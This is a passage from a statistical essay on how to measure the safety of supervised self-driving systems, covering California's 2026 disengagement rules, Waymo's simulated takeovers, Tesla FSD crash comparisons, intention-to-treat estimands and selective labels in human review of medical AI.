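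A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will probably have fewer crashes, but if it reports most of those takeovers, it will also have more disengagements on record, which looks bad. Since companies train and manage their own test drivers, they can influence both how often the drivers take over and whether the takeovers are reported.

### The rules adopted in April 2026

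California abolished the disengagement reports in regulations it approved on April 28, 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) that it would instead collect data on system failures, hard braking and vehicles stuck in traffic.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV agreed with companies that disengagements were the measure with the weakest link to safety, because test drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. It added that its data should reflect how the system performs rather than how cautiously a company operates it. The replacement also came from the consultation. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* mentions commenters who wanted reports of system failures instead, partly to reduce the burden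 of reporting harmless events.

The department was right that a cautious company should not look dangerous. But it described the old rule as covering any deactivation of autonomous mode, even a routine one, when the rule's text was narrower. If companies were reporting harmless takeovers, or disagreed about which to report, the department could have tightened the definition instead.

The new measure is called "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and watching the road. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines the failure as a malfunction, in the automated system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that leaves the automation incapable of "reliably performing its portion of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". The definition includes cases where the system's driving is degraded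 or inhibited.

A company testing with a driver must report each takeover the driver made in response to such a failure. It files the reports monthly, with the time, the location and a plain-language account of the cause. It must also report each vehicle's autonomous miles every month, so the department can calculate a rate per mile.

Some of the new regulations applied immediately, but companies did not have to start reporting system failures, miles and hard braking until 120 days after the effective date. If the rules took effect on the day they were approved, that requirement began on August 26, 2026. It does not apply to Level 2 systems such as Tesla's FSD (Supervised), because the regulations cover only Levels 3 to 5.

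### Is a successful rescue still reportable?

A takeover can be reportable even if nothing went wrong afterwards. The order requires companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company must report a failure even if its own simulator predicts that the car would have been fine without the takeover.

A crash in October 2021 shows the kind of failure the new rule handles well. A rounding error shut down the automated system of a Pony.ai test car, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds, according to the California State Assembly. If a test driver caught such a car in time, there would be no crash report, but the company would have to report the takeover because the system had plainly malfunctioned and could not go on driving.

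The research van that lost sight of a bus is harder to classify. Its software was still running and may have driven well a minute later, so a company could argue that the software had not lost the ability to drive "on a sustained basis". A regulator could reply that software accelerating towards a bus is driving in a degraded way. In practice, the company is the first to decide whether to file a report.

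On a plain reading of the current rule, some takeovers that prevented a failure are no longer reportable. The van once turned left across oncoming traffic while a bus hid an approaching car that had right of way. The software detected the car too late, and the safety driver intervened. Seegert and colleagues found that perception had worked as well as the blocked view allowed, but that the planning software had no way to anticipate a hidden vehicle. Nothing had malfunctioned, because the software never had that ability. The old rule would have covered this takeover, since safe operation required it.

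The new rule therefore removes many harmless takeovers from the data, but it may also remove takeovers that prevented a crash when the software was working as designed. The form lists the actions of other road users as a possible cause of a system failure, which suggests that the department expects some reports of difficult traffic situations. But a company can still say that there was no failure.

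Companies have a reason to read the definition narrowly, because when they apply to test without a driver, they must state how many system failures they had in the previous year. The department can demand up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a failure, but only if it knows that something happened.

The new reports of hard braking fill only part of the gap. They cover cases where the automated system brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. If the test driver brakes first, the automated system may never brake, so takeovers can censor this measure too.

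### How Waymo reconstructed its takeovers

Counting rules leave the counterfactual judgement to whoever fills in the form. Schwall and colleagues tried to make it by calculation for Waymo's cars in the Phoenix area, which drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019. (In clinical trials, statisticians call this a hypothetical strategy, because it estimates what would have happened without the interruption.) The simulation worked as follows:

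1. Take the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data.
2. Run the driving software on these data and calculate the path the car would have followed over the next few seconds.
3. Compare that path with the recorded movements of everyone else nearby. If the simulated car never overlaps with another road user, count no contact.
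4. If there is an overlap, replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would try to avoid the collision.
5. Check again for contact, and estimate the severity of any that remains.

The fourth step is necessary because other people react to what the car does. Suppose the software slows for a pedestrian standing near a crossing. The operator sees that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing and the car behind, which follows its recorded path, appears to drive into it. A real driver would probably have slowed down too.

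In Waymo's models, the other person can brake or swerve after a delay, within the limits of human ability. The engineers calibrated the models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions, and used different models for different road users, including truck drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

For each takeover, Waymo tested the software version that was driving at the time. Newer software would have produced fewer contacts, but Waymo had improved it using lessons from these same takeovers, so they would not have been a fair test of it.

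The engineers estimated the force on each vehicle from the type of object, the speed and the angle of impact. They used national crash data to estimate the chance of injury, then rated severity on the scale in ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics. The scale runs from S0, where nobody is likely to be hurt, to S3, where injuries may be critical. S1 means at least a 10% chance of a minor injury or worse.

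### What the takeovers had hidden

Of the 47 contacts in the paper, 18 are actual and 29 (62%) are simulated. Takeovers prevented 27 of the simulated contacts and made the other two milder. According to Waymo, no takeover caused a contact.

The contacts in the simulations were also of different kinds from those on the road:

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
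| Angled, between crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

An operator can often prevent a collision at a junction by braking early, so those collisions appear almost only in the simulations. An operator can do little when another vehicle hits a Waymo car that has already stopped, which happened in eight of the 14 actual rear-end contacts. Someone who saw only the actual contacts would therefore conclude that the main problem was other drivers running into the back of Waymo's cars.

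The software's own manoeuvres are also easier to see in the simulated contacts. In six of them, the Waymo car changed lanes or turned right into the path of another vehicle. Other drivers contributed to several of these, for example by speeding or by trying to pass a turning car on the right. None of the 18 actual contacts was of this kind. Only two of all the simulated contacts also happened in reality, so ordinary crash records could have shown at most two of the six.

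The hidden contacts were also somewhat more serious. Sixteen of the 30 contacts rated S0 (53%) were simulated, as were 13 of the 17 rated S1 (76%). In the most severe contact, which was also simulated, an oncoming car turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the software braked but didn't avoid the collision. A good supervisor would try to prevent serious contacts more often than trivial ones, but the numbers are too small to prove that operators do.

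Many of these cases would probably fall outside California's new reporting rule. In one simulation, a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign. The software predicted that the truck would pull out. It braked as hard as it could, but slowed only from 44 mph to 31 mph before the collision. An operator prevented a crash that would probably have set off an airbag, but the software's response is hard to call a malfunction.

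The paper reports no contacts rated S2 or S3, but this is weak evidence about serious crashes. Even with none in 6.1 million miles, the true rate could be as high as about one per 2 million miles. The simulation also stops at the first impact, so it leaves out what follows, such as a car being pushed into another lane. This probably matters little on the roads Waymo used. In police data for similar roads, no second impact was more severe than the first in 99% of collisions between vehicles and 95% of fatal ones.

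The 62% figure is not a reliable estimate for other fleets. Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, monitored them for drowsiness and gave them no task except supervision. Ordinary owners of a Level 2 car would presumably prevent a smaller share of contacts. The cars also stayed on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less and did not drive without an operator in heavy rain or dust storms.

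### Can a developer's simulation be trusted?

Waymo wrote the driving software, ran the simulations and built the models of other road users. Those models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation, and Waymo says it hopes the paper will increase public confidence. But the company does not seem to have wanted only a flattering number, because it published 27 simulated contacts as well as the 20 that happened, used its older software and included trivial events such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a parked car.

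Some of Waymo's assumptions also made its safety record look worse. In one case, a driver was heading the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped, but Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to avoid it, so the two collided head-on at 29 mph. If Waymo had assumed that the driver would avoid the car, the paper would have left out one of its most serious events.

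These choices make it less likely that Waymo deliberately skewed the results in its own favour, but they don't show that the simulation is accurate. The order of the steps also creates a bias, because Waymo modelled another person's reaction only if the first comparison showed an overlap. Modelling could therefore remove a contact but not add one. Suppose a cyclist brakes because the operator takes over and swerves. The cyclist also brakes in the recording, so the simulated car may pass safely in front. If the software had stayed in control, the cyclist might have kept going and hit the car.

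Each model also produces a single reaction, whereas real people vary. Suppose that in each of 100 takeovers, an alert driver would have avoided the car, but the 5% of drivers looking at a phone would not. Simulating a typical driver gives no contacts, but the expected number is five. The simulation can also overcount, because a contact that only 60% of drivers would have had counts as a whole one. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge both kinds of error and suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes, which would let an analyst add up the probabilities instead of counting each outcome as either a contact or not.

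Small error rates in the simulator matter because prevented contacts are so rare. The 29 simulated contacts came from less than 0.1% of disengagements, so there were more than 29,000 disengagements, or at least one every 210 miles on average. If the simulator wrongly predicted a contact in one out of every 2,000 harmless cases, about half of the 29 would be false. If it missed a contact in one out of every 1,000 disengagements, it would have missed about as many as it found. Most disengagements were presumably routine and easy to classify, so actual errors may be much rarer, but the paper gives no error rate.

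The simulation is most reliable in the first few seconds. After that, the simulated car may be far from where the real car recorded its sensor data. If the software would have driven 5 metres per second faster than the operator, the two cars are 15 metres apart after three seconds, and their sensors would record different things. A few seconds are usually enough to show whether an imminent collision would have happened, but not whether a car that took a wrong turn would have got into trouble a minute later.

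Driverless cars allow a more direct check, because nobody inside can take over. Waymo's supervised miles had 46 of the 47 contacts, including simulated ones. At that rate, we would expect about 0.5 contacts in the 65,000 driverless miles, or 0.2 if we count only the 19 contacts that actually happened under supervision. The driverless cars had one contact, when another car hit a Waymo car from behind. That is compatible with either figure, and Waymo had extended the driverless period to September 2020 to include it.

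Waymo now has enough mileage for a much better test. Its cars covered 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. The company could simulate the takeovers from the last months of supervised testing in a city, predict a contact rate, and compare it with the rate in the first driverless months on the same streets. The software would have to be nearly the same in both periods, or the comparison would measure software improvements as well as the simulator's accuracy.

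### Expert review

People can also judge takeovers without a simulator. For the research van, one expert examined the recordings and the software's internal data after each ride and assigned each takeover a category and a cause. This works for failures that a collision model ignores, such as a van stuck behind parked cars. But the results depend heavily on the reviewer. Seegert and colleagues call their severity ratings subjective and recommend adding objective measures such as time-to-collision, as well as asking drivers why they intervened. With only one reviewer, they could not measure how often two experts would agree.

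The reviewer also knew that the driver had taken over, which can make a situation look more dangerous than it was. A blinded review would reduce this problem. Two or more experts would independently watch clips that stop just before a possible takeover, without knowing the company, the software version or whether anyone intervened. Some clips would come from drives in which the software stayed in control, so the organisers could check the experts' predictions against what happened.

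That check would still be imperfect, because supervisors had a reason not to take over on those drives, and the drives may be easier to judge. Experts would also struggle to tell from video alone what the software was about to do. Running the software in simulation is a better way to find out, so it would be sensible to show experts the simulated path and ask them how other road users would have reacted.

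Reviewers' mistakes need not ruin the total if their error rates are known. Suppose experts review the hypothetical fleet's 990 takeovers, correctly flag 90% of the 90 dangerous ones, and wrongly flag 10% of the 900 harmless ones. They flag 81 + 90 = 171, almost twice the true number. An analyst can correct this:

dangerous takeovers = (flagged − false-alarm rate × all takeovers) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

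Here that is (171 − 99) ÷ 0.8 = 90, which is correct. But if the experts' false-alarm rate was actually 8%, they would flag 153, and an analyst who still assumed 10% would get 68. When most takeovers are harmless, even a good reviewer's false-alarm rate has to be measured on many harmless clips before the corrected count is reliable.

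## Intention-to-treat and the choice of what to estimate

Simulation and expert review help an analyst estimate how many crashes supervisors prevented, but some decisions don't depend on that number. A regulator deciding whether to allow a supervised system mainly wants to know whether owners crash less once they have it. Medical researchers can answer that kind of question without judging what each interruption of treatment prevented.

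### Patients who stop taking a drug

Suppose researchers randomly assign 1,000 patients to a drug and 1,000 to a placebo. In each group, 200 patients are very ill and have a 50% risk of dying during the trial, and the other 800 have a 10% risk. The drug has no effect on survival, so 180 patients die in each group. But it causes nausea, and the 200 very ill patients in the drug group stop taking it in the first week.

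The drug's apparent effect depends on where the analyst puts those 200 patients:

| Analysis | Deaths in drug group | Deaths in comparison group | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | None |
| Per-protocol | 80 of 800 (10%) | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 44% lower risk |
| As-treated | 80 of 800 (10%) | 280 of 1,200 (23%) | 57% lower risk |

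Intention-to-treat analysis keeps all patients in their assigned groups and correctly finds no effect. Per-protocol analysis drops the patients who departed from the plan. Only the healthier patients remain in the drug group, so a useless drug seems to save lives. As-treated analysis sorts patients by what they took, so the 200 who stopped count as untreated and their 100 deaths move to the comparison group.

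Random assignment made the two groups alike at the start. Per-protocol and as-treated analyses lose that advantage because their comparison groups depend on patients' later choices.

### Engaged miles are as-treated miles

Crashes per engaged mile is an as-treated rate. The driver, rather than an experimenter, decides from moment to moment whether the system is on, and can move the next mile into the manual group by touching the brake. Patients usually stop a drug once, over days or weeks, while drivers may switch the system on and off several times in one trip, sometimes because of a danger a few seconds ahead.

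An intention-to-treat analysis of driving would compare whole cars, counting every crash of cars with the system and of similar cars without it, whoever was in control. The hypothetical fleet in the earlier example also drove 10 million miles by hand and had 20 unrelated crashes, which brings its total to 40 crashes in 20 million miles, or 2 per million. If similar cars without the system also crash twice per million miles, the system has made no difference.

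This analysis needs no attribution window, because a crash stays on the car's record even when control passes to a human. In the same example, changing the window made the system look anywhere from equally safe to three times as safe as manual driving, but the total stayed at 40.

### Five ways to handle a takeover

Under ICH E9(R1), a 2019 guideline from an international council of drug regulators and pharmaceutical companies, researchers should define what they want to estimate before they choose a statistical method. The definition, called an estimand, specifies the treatment, the patients, the outcome and the summary measure, such as a difference in risk. It also specifies how to handle intercurrent events. These are events after treatment starts that change what the outcome means or prevent researchers from measuring it, such as stopping the drug or having rescue surgery.

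A takeover is an intercurrent event in a supervised drive. The guideline describes five strategies, which give very different results for the hypothetical fleet's 10 million engaged miles:

| Strategy | Failures | A decision it could inform |
|---|---|---|
| While on treatment | 10 | What a manufacturer owes if it pays for crashes under software control |
| Treatment policy | 20 | Whether to sell the supervised system |
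| Hypothetical | 100 | Whether to remove the supervisor |
| Composite, every takeover a failure | 1,000 | How many supervisors a service needs |
| Composite, only necessary takeovers | 100 | Which software faults to fix first |
| Principal stratum | 10, on slightly fewer miles | Which of two versions is safer on drives that supervisors leave alone |

The while-on-treatment strategy ignores everything after the takeover. It makes sense in a trial of pain relief for dying patients, where researchers want to know how much pain the patients have while they are alive. It is less useful to someone buying a car, because they will still be in the car after they take the wheel, and what happens then matters to them too.

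The treatment-policy strategy counts the outcome whether or not a takeover happened first. Intention-to-treat analysis normally estimates the quantity defined this way. The count includes the 10 crashes that followed a takeover and the 10 that happened with the system engaged, but not the 80 that supervisors prevented, because those never happened. This strategy is right for a product whose buyers will also supervise it.

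The hypothetical strategy, which Waymo's simulations followed, also counts the 80 crashes that supervisors prevented. A company that removes the steering wheel needs this total, even though it is the hardest to estimate.

A composite strategy counts the intercurrent event, here a takeover, as a failure. The fleet's 10 engaged crashes and 990 takeovers make 1,000 failures. The 10 crashes after a takeover are already included in the 990. If only the 90 takeovers in dangerous situations are added to the engaged crashes, the total is 100. This matches the hypothetical strategy only because each of those situations would have ended in a crash without the takeover. The composite count would be higher if rescuing a car stuck behind a parked van also counted as a "necessary" takeover.

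The principal-stratum strategy restricts the question to cases in which the intercurrent event would not occur. In a trial, these might be the patients who would tolerate the drug if they received it, and in driving they are the drives in which nobody would take over. Comparing two software versions this way requires finding drives in which supervisors would not take over with either version, but each drive happens with only one. The strategy is also wrong for deciding whether to remove the supervisor, because it leaves out the drives in which the supervisor was needed.

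The unit of analysis matters as well as the strategy. If drivers switch the system on only in good weather, a treatment-policy count for drives that began with the system on still describes good-weather driving. Assigning whole cars for a year keeps the drivers' choice from determining which trips are counted, because hand-driven trips in snow count too.

### Tesla's highway comparison

From January to October 2025, Tesla recorded 142 major collisions in 1,206 million highway miles with FSD on, or 0.118 per million miles. Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had 2,430 in 11,409 million miles, or 0.213 per million. The rate ratio is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.66, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

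This is close to a while-on-treatment estimate, extended by Tesla's five-second rule. It is much fairer than some of Tesla's earlier comparisons. The claim that FSD was ten times safer compared Tesla crashes in which an airbag deployed with US crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician who redid the calculation for Reuters, found a factor of about three when he counted airbag crashes on both sides. His calculation still compared Teslas averaging about four years old with American vehicles averaging almost 13.

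Koopman made a similar correction to Tesla's safety report of November 2025. By the report's figures, cars on FSD went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average US car. Compared with Teslas with active safety features and FSD off, they went 1.8 times as far, which matches a rate ratio of 0.55.

Tesla has changed its comparison group before. In January 2023, it revised its old quarterly reports on Autopilot and merged two manual groups, with and without active safety features, into one. Goodall found in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) that the merged group averaged 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles, more than either old group (48.7 with the features and 69.7 without). The merged rate should have been close to the rate with the features, because drivers rarely turn them off. For the 11 quarters with both sets of figures, Autopilot's apparent advantage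 grew from 43% to 62%, although its crash rate barely changed. Goodall could not establish the reason from the published data. The 2026 dossier reports the two manual groups separately, which avoids the problem.

### Easy miles and different drivers

Tesla also warns in the dossier that drivers' choices about where and when to use FSD may introduce "potential selection effects", and that readers should not treat the comparisons as "causal estimates from a randomized experiment." Yet elsewhere in the dossier it concludes that FSD "remains 45% safer" than manually driven Teslas on highways. The data support the weaker claim that the collision rate was 45% lower on the highway miles that drivers chose to hand over.

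Road type shows how much selection can matter. In the dossier's figures for all roads combined, there were 0.20 major collisions per million miles with FSD and 0.51 without it, a ratio of 0.39. But a larger share of FSD miles were on highways, where collisions are rarer. If manual driving had the same mix of roads as FSD, its rate would be 0.39 per million miles and the ratio would be 0.51. Adjusting only for road type, in four categories, shrinks the apparent reduction from 61% to 49%.

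The same adjustment removed most of Autopilot's advantage. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, studied Tesla's quarterly figures from mid-2018 to early 2021. Drivers covered 93% of their Autopilot miles on freeways, but 30% of their manual miles. In a large study of American drivers, crashes were about twice as frequent per mile off the freeway. Autopilot's crash rate was 43% lower than that of manual driving before Goodall adjusted for road type and 10% lower afterward, and in two of the 11 quarters the adjusted rate was higher for Autopilot. The 10% is a rough estimate, because the road shares came from a study of 28 cars, many of them driven around Boston, and Goodall had to assume that crash rates on and off the freeway differed by the same ratio for Teslas.

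Autopilot's history doesn't prove that FSD's advantage would also vanish. Tesla has already separated highways from other roads, and FSD still had lower collision rates on both. Goodall noted that drivers often turned Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, both risky manoeuvres. FSD can do both itself, so that source of bias is probably smaller now.

But conditions also vary within a road type, and Tesla cannot adjust for most of them. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch off and also makes driving more dangerous for humans, so the hardest minutes are counted as manual driving. According to Reuters, research also shows that drivers often avoid assistance systems in complicated traffic where they feel unsafe using them.

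Selection by road conditions alone would have to be severe to explain the whole 45% gap, though it could easily explain part of it. Suppose FSD makes no difference to safety, and some highway miles are six times as dangerous as the rest because of storms, roadworks or heavy traffic. If these hard miles make up 20% of manual driving but only 2% of FSD driving, the rate ratio is 1.1 ÷ 2.0 = 0.55, which matches the full gap. If they made up 5% of FSD driving instead, the ratio would be about 0.63.

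Other factors may also affect the comparison. Koopman points out that owners who pay for FSD may be more mature drivers or live in areas with better roads. Tesla's manual group includes cars whose owners never use FSD, so the comparison is partly between different people. The short attribution window may also move a few crashes into the manual group. When a crash destroys the car's electronics, Tesla may never receive the data, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which the company said this had happened. That loss would distort the ratio only if it was more common in one group than the other.

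The dossier's lane-change figures are also a reason for caution. Off the highway, FSD had 34 minor collisions in 214 million lane changes, and manual drivers had 1,158 in 394 million. FSD's rate was 95% lower, whereas its rate of minor collisions in all driving was only 48% to 59% lower, depending on the road. FSD may be unusually good at changing lanes, but people also swerve into another lane to avoid something, and if they do so by hand, those emergencies count as manual driving.

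Koopman concluded from the 2025 report that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. The 2026 dossier supports the somewhat firmer judgement that attentive owners who use FSD on highway miles they choose probably crash no more often than they would driving manually, and quite possibly less often. The 45% figure likely overstates the benefit.

### Customer data from Europe

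When Tesla first sent its dossier to European regulators in April 2026, it had no European FSD customers to study. Its engineering drivers had covered 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without a collision that Tesla attributed to the software. At the North American rate for manual driving, that distance would produce only 0.4 major collisions on average, so the absence of any is weak evidence of safety.

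*Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports similar objections from seven traffic-safety researchers. They criticised Tesla for comparing its own professional drivers with ordinary owners, and for using honking and indicator use, among other measures, as substitutes for crashes. The supervisor is part of the treatment in an estimand, so a trial in which engineers supervise the software tests a different treatment from the one customers will receive.

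Tesla later released European customer figures, which it updated on September 1. Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote* gives the updated counts for five countries from April to August 2026, and Alvarez adds the distances:

| Road | Collisions with FSD | Distance with FSD | Manual collisions | Manual distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 65.5 million km | 137 | 578.1 million km |
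| Other | 9 | 36.6 million km | 490 | 717.6 million km |

Tesla reported 4.1 times fewer collisions with FSD, which is the ratio of the rates for both types of road combined. But highways made up 64% of the FSD distance and 45% of the manual distance. With the FSD mix of roads, manual driving would have produced about 40 collisions over the same distance, which lowers the factor to 3.4.

A count of 12 is also small, so random variation alone gives the factor of 3.4 a 95% range of roughly 1.9 to 6.5. Such counts can change quickly, as the highway figures show. EVwire (2026) reported that by July 26, FSD had no highway collisions in 41.9 million km, compared with 88 in 429.3 million km of manual driving. If Tesla did not revise the earlier figures, all three FSD highway collisions happened in the following four weeks. Even in those weeks, the FSD rate was less than half the manual rate.

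The European data come from ordinary owners, so the objection about professional drivers doesn't apply. The owners still chose when to turn FSD on, and they were among the first in Europe to have it. New users might supervise more carefully than they will after a year of uneventful driving, or less skilfully because they don't yet know the system's weaknesses.

The EU vote on Tesla's FSD, once expected on October 6, may now take place on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The *Q&A* also says Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, is a non-governmental organisation that has asked member states to vote no. San Vicente (2026) reports in *L'Europe vote le 15 décembre sur le FSD de Tesla* that twelve EU countries have already accepted the system.

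### Comparing cars instead of miles

Insurance records allow an analysis closer to intention-to-treat. An insurer usually knows which features a car left the factory with, even if nobody recorded whether they were on during a crash. Researchers can therefore compare claims per insured car for the same model with and without a driver-assistance system, adjusting for factors such as the driver's age. The comparison includes all claims, even those from trips on which the driver never used the system.

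The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have made such comparisons for partial automation in Nissan and BMW models. Koopman notes that IIHS has concluded that features like FSD are for convenience, not safety. In a letter to ministers, ETSC likewise argues that independent research has found no safety benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires.

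However, cars are not equipped at random. People who pay for an optional system may drive differently from people who don't, and manufacturers often sell it in a package with other safety features. Results from other makes may also have little bearing on FSD, which works on city streets as well as highways. The method is harder to apply to Teslas because an insurer can't tell from the hardware whether an owner has paid for the software. The insurer would need Tesla's subscription records.

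The bigger difficulty is dilution. If owners rarely turn a system on, even a very effective one will hardly change their total number of crashes. Front crash prevention has little dilution because it is on almost all the time. According to Goodall, HLDI researchers found 93% of 659 such systems switched on in cars brought in for servicing in 2016. For FSD, Koopman divided Tesla's total of 6.4 billion FSD miles by the roughly 2.9 million equipped US vehicles and got about 2,200 miles per vehicle over its whole life. Many of those owners had presumably never paid for the feature.

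Tesla's North American figures show how much dilution to expect. Cars on FSD covered about 7% of the miles in the 2025 comparison and had 382 major collisions. At the manual rates for the same roads, there would have been about 752 on those miles. Even if FSD caused the whole difference, it reduced the combined total from about 13,420 to 13,050, or less than 3%.

A trial with two equal groups would need about 17,000 major collisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% reduction. If the system halved crashes on every mile, about 50 in the comparison group would be enough.

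A finding of no overall effect is therefore compatible with a large effect while the system is in use. Suppose equipped cars have 1% fewer claims, with a confidence interval from 4% fewer to 2% more. If the system is in use for driving that carries a tenth of the crash risk, its effect on claims from that driving could be anything from a 40% reduction to a 20% increase. The narrow interval is good evidence that selling the system has not changed road safety much, but it leaves the effect of using the system very uncertain.

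### Randomising access

A company could deal with both selection and dilution by giving the system to owners at random. It could do so cheaply with a free trial:

1. Choose owners who have the necessary hardware but not the software, and who say they would like to try it.
2. Give access to a random half of them and make the others wait.
3. Count every collision in both groups over the same period, whoever was driving.
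4. Compare the totals. This is the intention-to-treat effect of access.
5. Divide the difference by the distance that the first group drove with the system on.

The last step is an instrumental-variable analysis, with the random offer as the instrument. The offer changes how much people use the system but is unrelated to the weather, the road or the driver's skill.

Suppose each group drives a billion miles. The group without access to the system has 500 major collisions. The group with access uses the system for 40% of its miles and has 440, or 12% fewer. If the whole difference comes from the 400 million miles with the system on, the system prevented 60 ÷ 400 = 0.15 collisions per million of those miles.

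An as-treated analysis of the group with access could greatly overstate the system's benefit. Say 80 of the group's 440 collisions happened in 400 million miles with the system on, and 360 in 600 million miles by hand. The rates are 0.2 and 0.6 per million miles, so the system seems to cut collisions by 67%. But comparison with the other group shows that the miles people handed over were easier and would have had 80 + 60 = 140 collisions without the system, so the true reduction on those miles is 43%.

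Attribution windows could distort the as-treated result further. If 20 of the 80 collisions came shortly after a takeover and the company counted them as manual, the apparent reduction would rise to 76%. The randomised comparison would still show 60 fewer collisions, because reclassifying a crash does not change the group's total.

Manually driven Teslas in the US cover two billion miles in less than a month, but a trial of that size would still give an imprecise result. Chance alone could make the difference of 60 come out anywhere from about zero to 120, so Tesla would want to run the trial for longer or enrol more cars. Enrolling people who intend to use the system heavily would also help by reducing dilution.

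The division in step 5 also assumes that the offer affects collisions only through the miles driven with the system on. Owners who get used to the software might become worse at driving by hand, or make late-night trips they would otherwise have skipped. Koopman mentions anecdotal reports of drunk drivers relying on FSD. If access causes extra trips, researchers should compare collisions per car as well as per mile, because extra driving reduces the benefit of safer miles. The intention-to-treat comparison in step 4 includes all these side effects, so it is the more reliable of the two results.

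The instrumental-variable estimate also applies only to the miles that people hand over to the system when they get the chance. It would not show how the system performs in a snowstorm if every driver turns it off when snow starts.

### Does this measure the team or the machine?

Intention-to-treat measures the safety of the driver and software together, not the software alone. For a Level 2 system, that is what a regulator needs to know, because everyone who buys FSD (Supervised) also has to supervise it. Even terrible mistakes by the software would not make the roads more dangerous if owners caught all of them without much effort. But if excellent software made its owners careless, selling it would cause real harm through the crashes that resulted.

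A drug trial works the same way. Patients forget doses and stop taking the drug when they feel sick, and a health service that wants to know how many lives a prescription will save has to include those patients in the analysis. Excluding them would give the drug's effect in ideal patients, whom doctors rarely treat.

The objection is correct when someone uses the team's result to describe the machine. If people driving by hand crash as often as the hypothetical fleet does under supervision, selling the supervised system does not increase crashes, but removing the supervisors would still multiply the system's crashes by five. Even a perfect randomised trial of access would not reveal that increase, because nobody in it uses the system unsupervised.

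Randomisation can still show how much the human contributes. A company could randomly assign drivers using the same software to stricter or looser attention monitoring. If the drivers under stricter monitoring crashed less, the difference would show roughly how much the combined record of driver and software depends on the driver's alertness. It would not give the software's unsupervised failure rate, because drivers under looser monitoring would still sometimes take over.

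When a car has no driver to take over, a while-on-treatment count, a treatment-policy count and a hypothetical count all give the same number, apart from any effect of remote staff. Waymo can therefore compare its driverless cars directly with human drivers. Reuters reports that Waymo adjusts for the places where its cars operate, and Koopman cites its claim of 79% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys. The comparison can still be biased if the human drivers face different roads or report fewer of their crashes, but Waymo's crash figures don't reflect a supervisor's skill.

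## Human review of AI in medicine and software

A driver who takes the wheel replaces the software for the rest of the manoeuvre. A doctor who disagrees with an AI system's diagnosis writes down a different one, and a programmer may keep half of an agent's code and rewrite the rest. Like takeovers, these corrections can hide the AI's failures, and in medicine they can also hide its successes.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

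When a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have missed the court date. Researchers checking an algorithm that predicts missed court dates can therefore use only the defendants whom judges released. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses this example to explain selective labels, which arise when a human decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome.

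Suppose an AI system marks 100 mammograms as suspicious. Radiologists agree with 70 of the warnings and order biopsies, which find 35 cancers. They dismiss the other 30, so those women have no biopsy. The system's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct, is 50% if the hospital leaves out the dismissed cases and 35% if it treats them as false alarms. The true figure could be anywhere from 35% to 65%, depending on how many of the 30 women have cancer.

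*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the problem as an equation:

Y = Z × Y*

Here Y* is the true outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for none), Z is 1 if somebody tested the patient and 0 if not, and Y is the outcome recorded in the data. A Y of 0 can mean that the patient is healthy or that nobody tested them, much as a drive without a crash can mean that the software drove well or that a supervisor took over in time.

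The 50% figure is the probability of cancer given a warning that a radiologist took seriously. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about models trained on such data, which learn P(Y | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X is the information available to the model and D is the human decision. If radiologists dismiss the least worrying scans, 50% is too high for the 100 warnings as a whole, and their good judgement makes the AI look more precise than it is.

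The remedies for informative censoring apply here too, but they are unreliable when experts act on information missing from the data, such as a lump a radiologist has felt. The 2018 paper suggests treating the outcome as known in cases where experts consistently make the same decision. This helps if the experts agree because they are right, but it would also teach the model any mistake they share.

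A later scan may also reveal a tumour that both the AI and the radiologist missed, because the tumour will probably keep growing. In driving, later records never show a crash that the driver prevented.

### Correct warnings that look false

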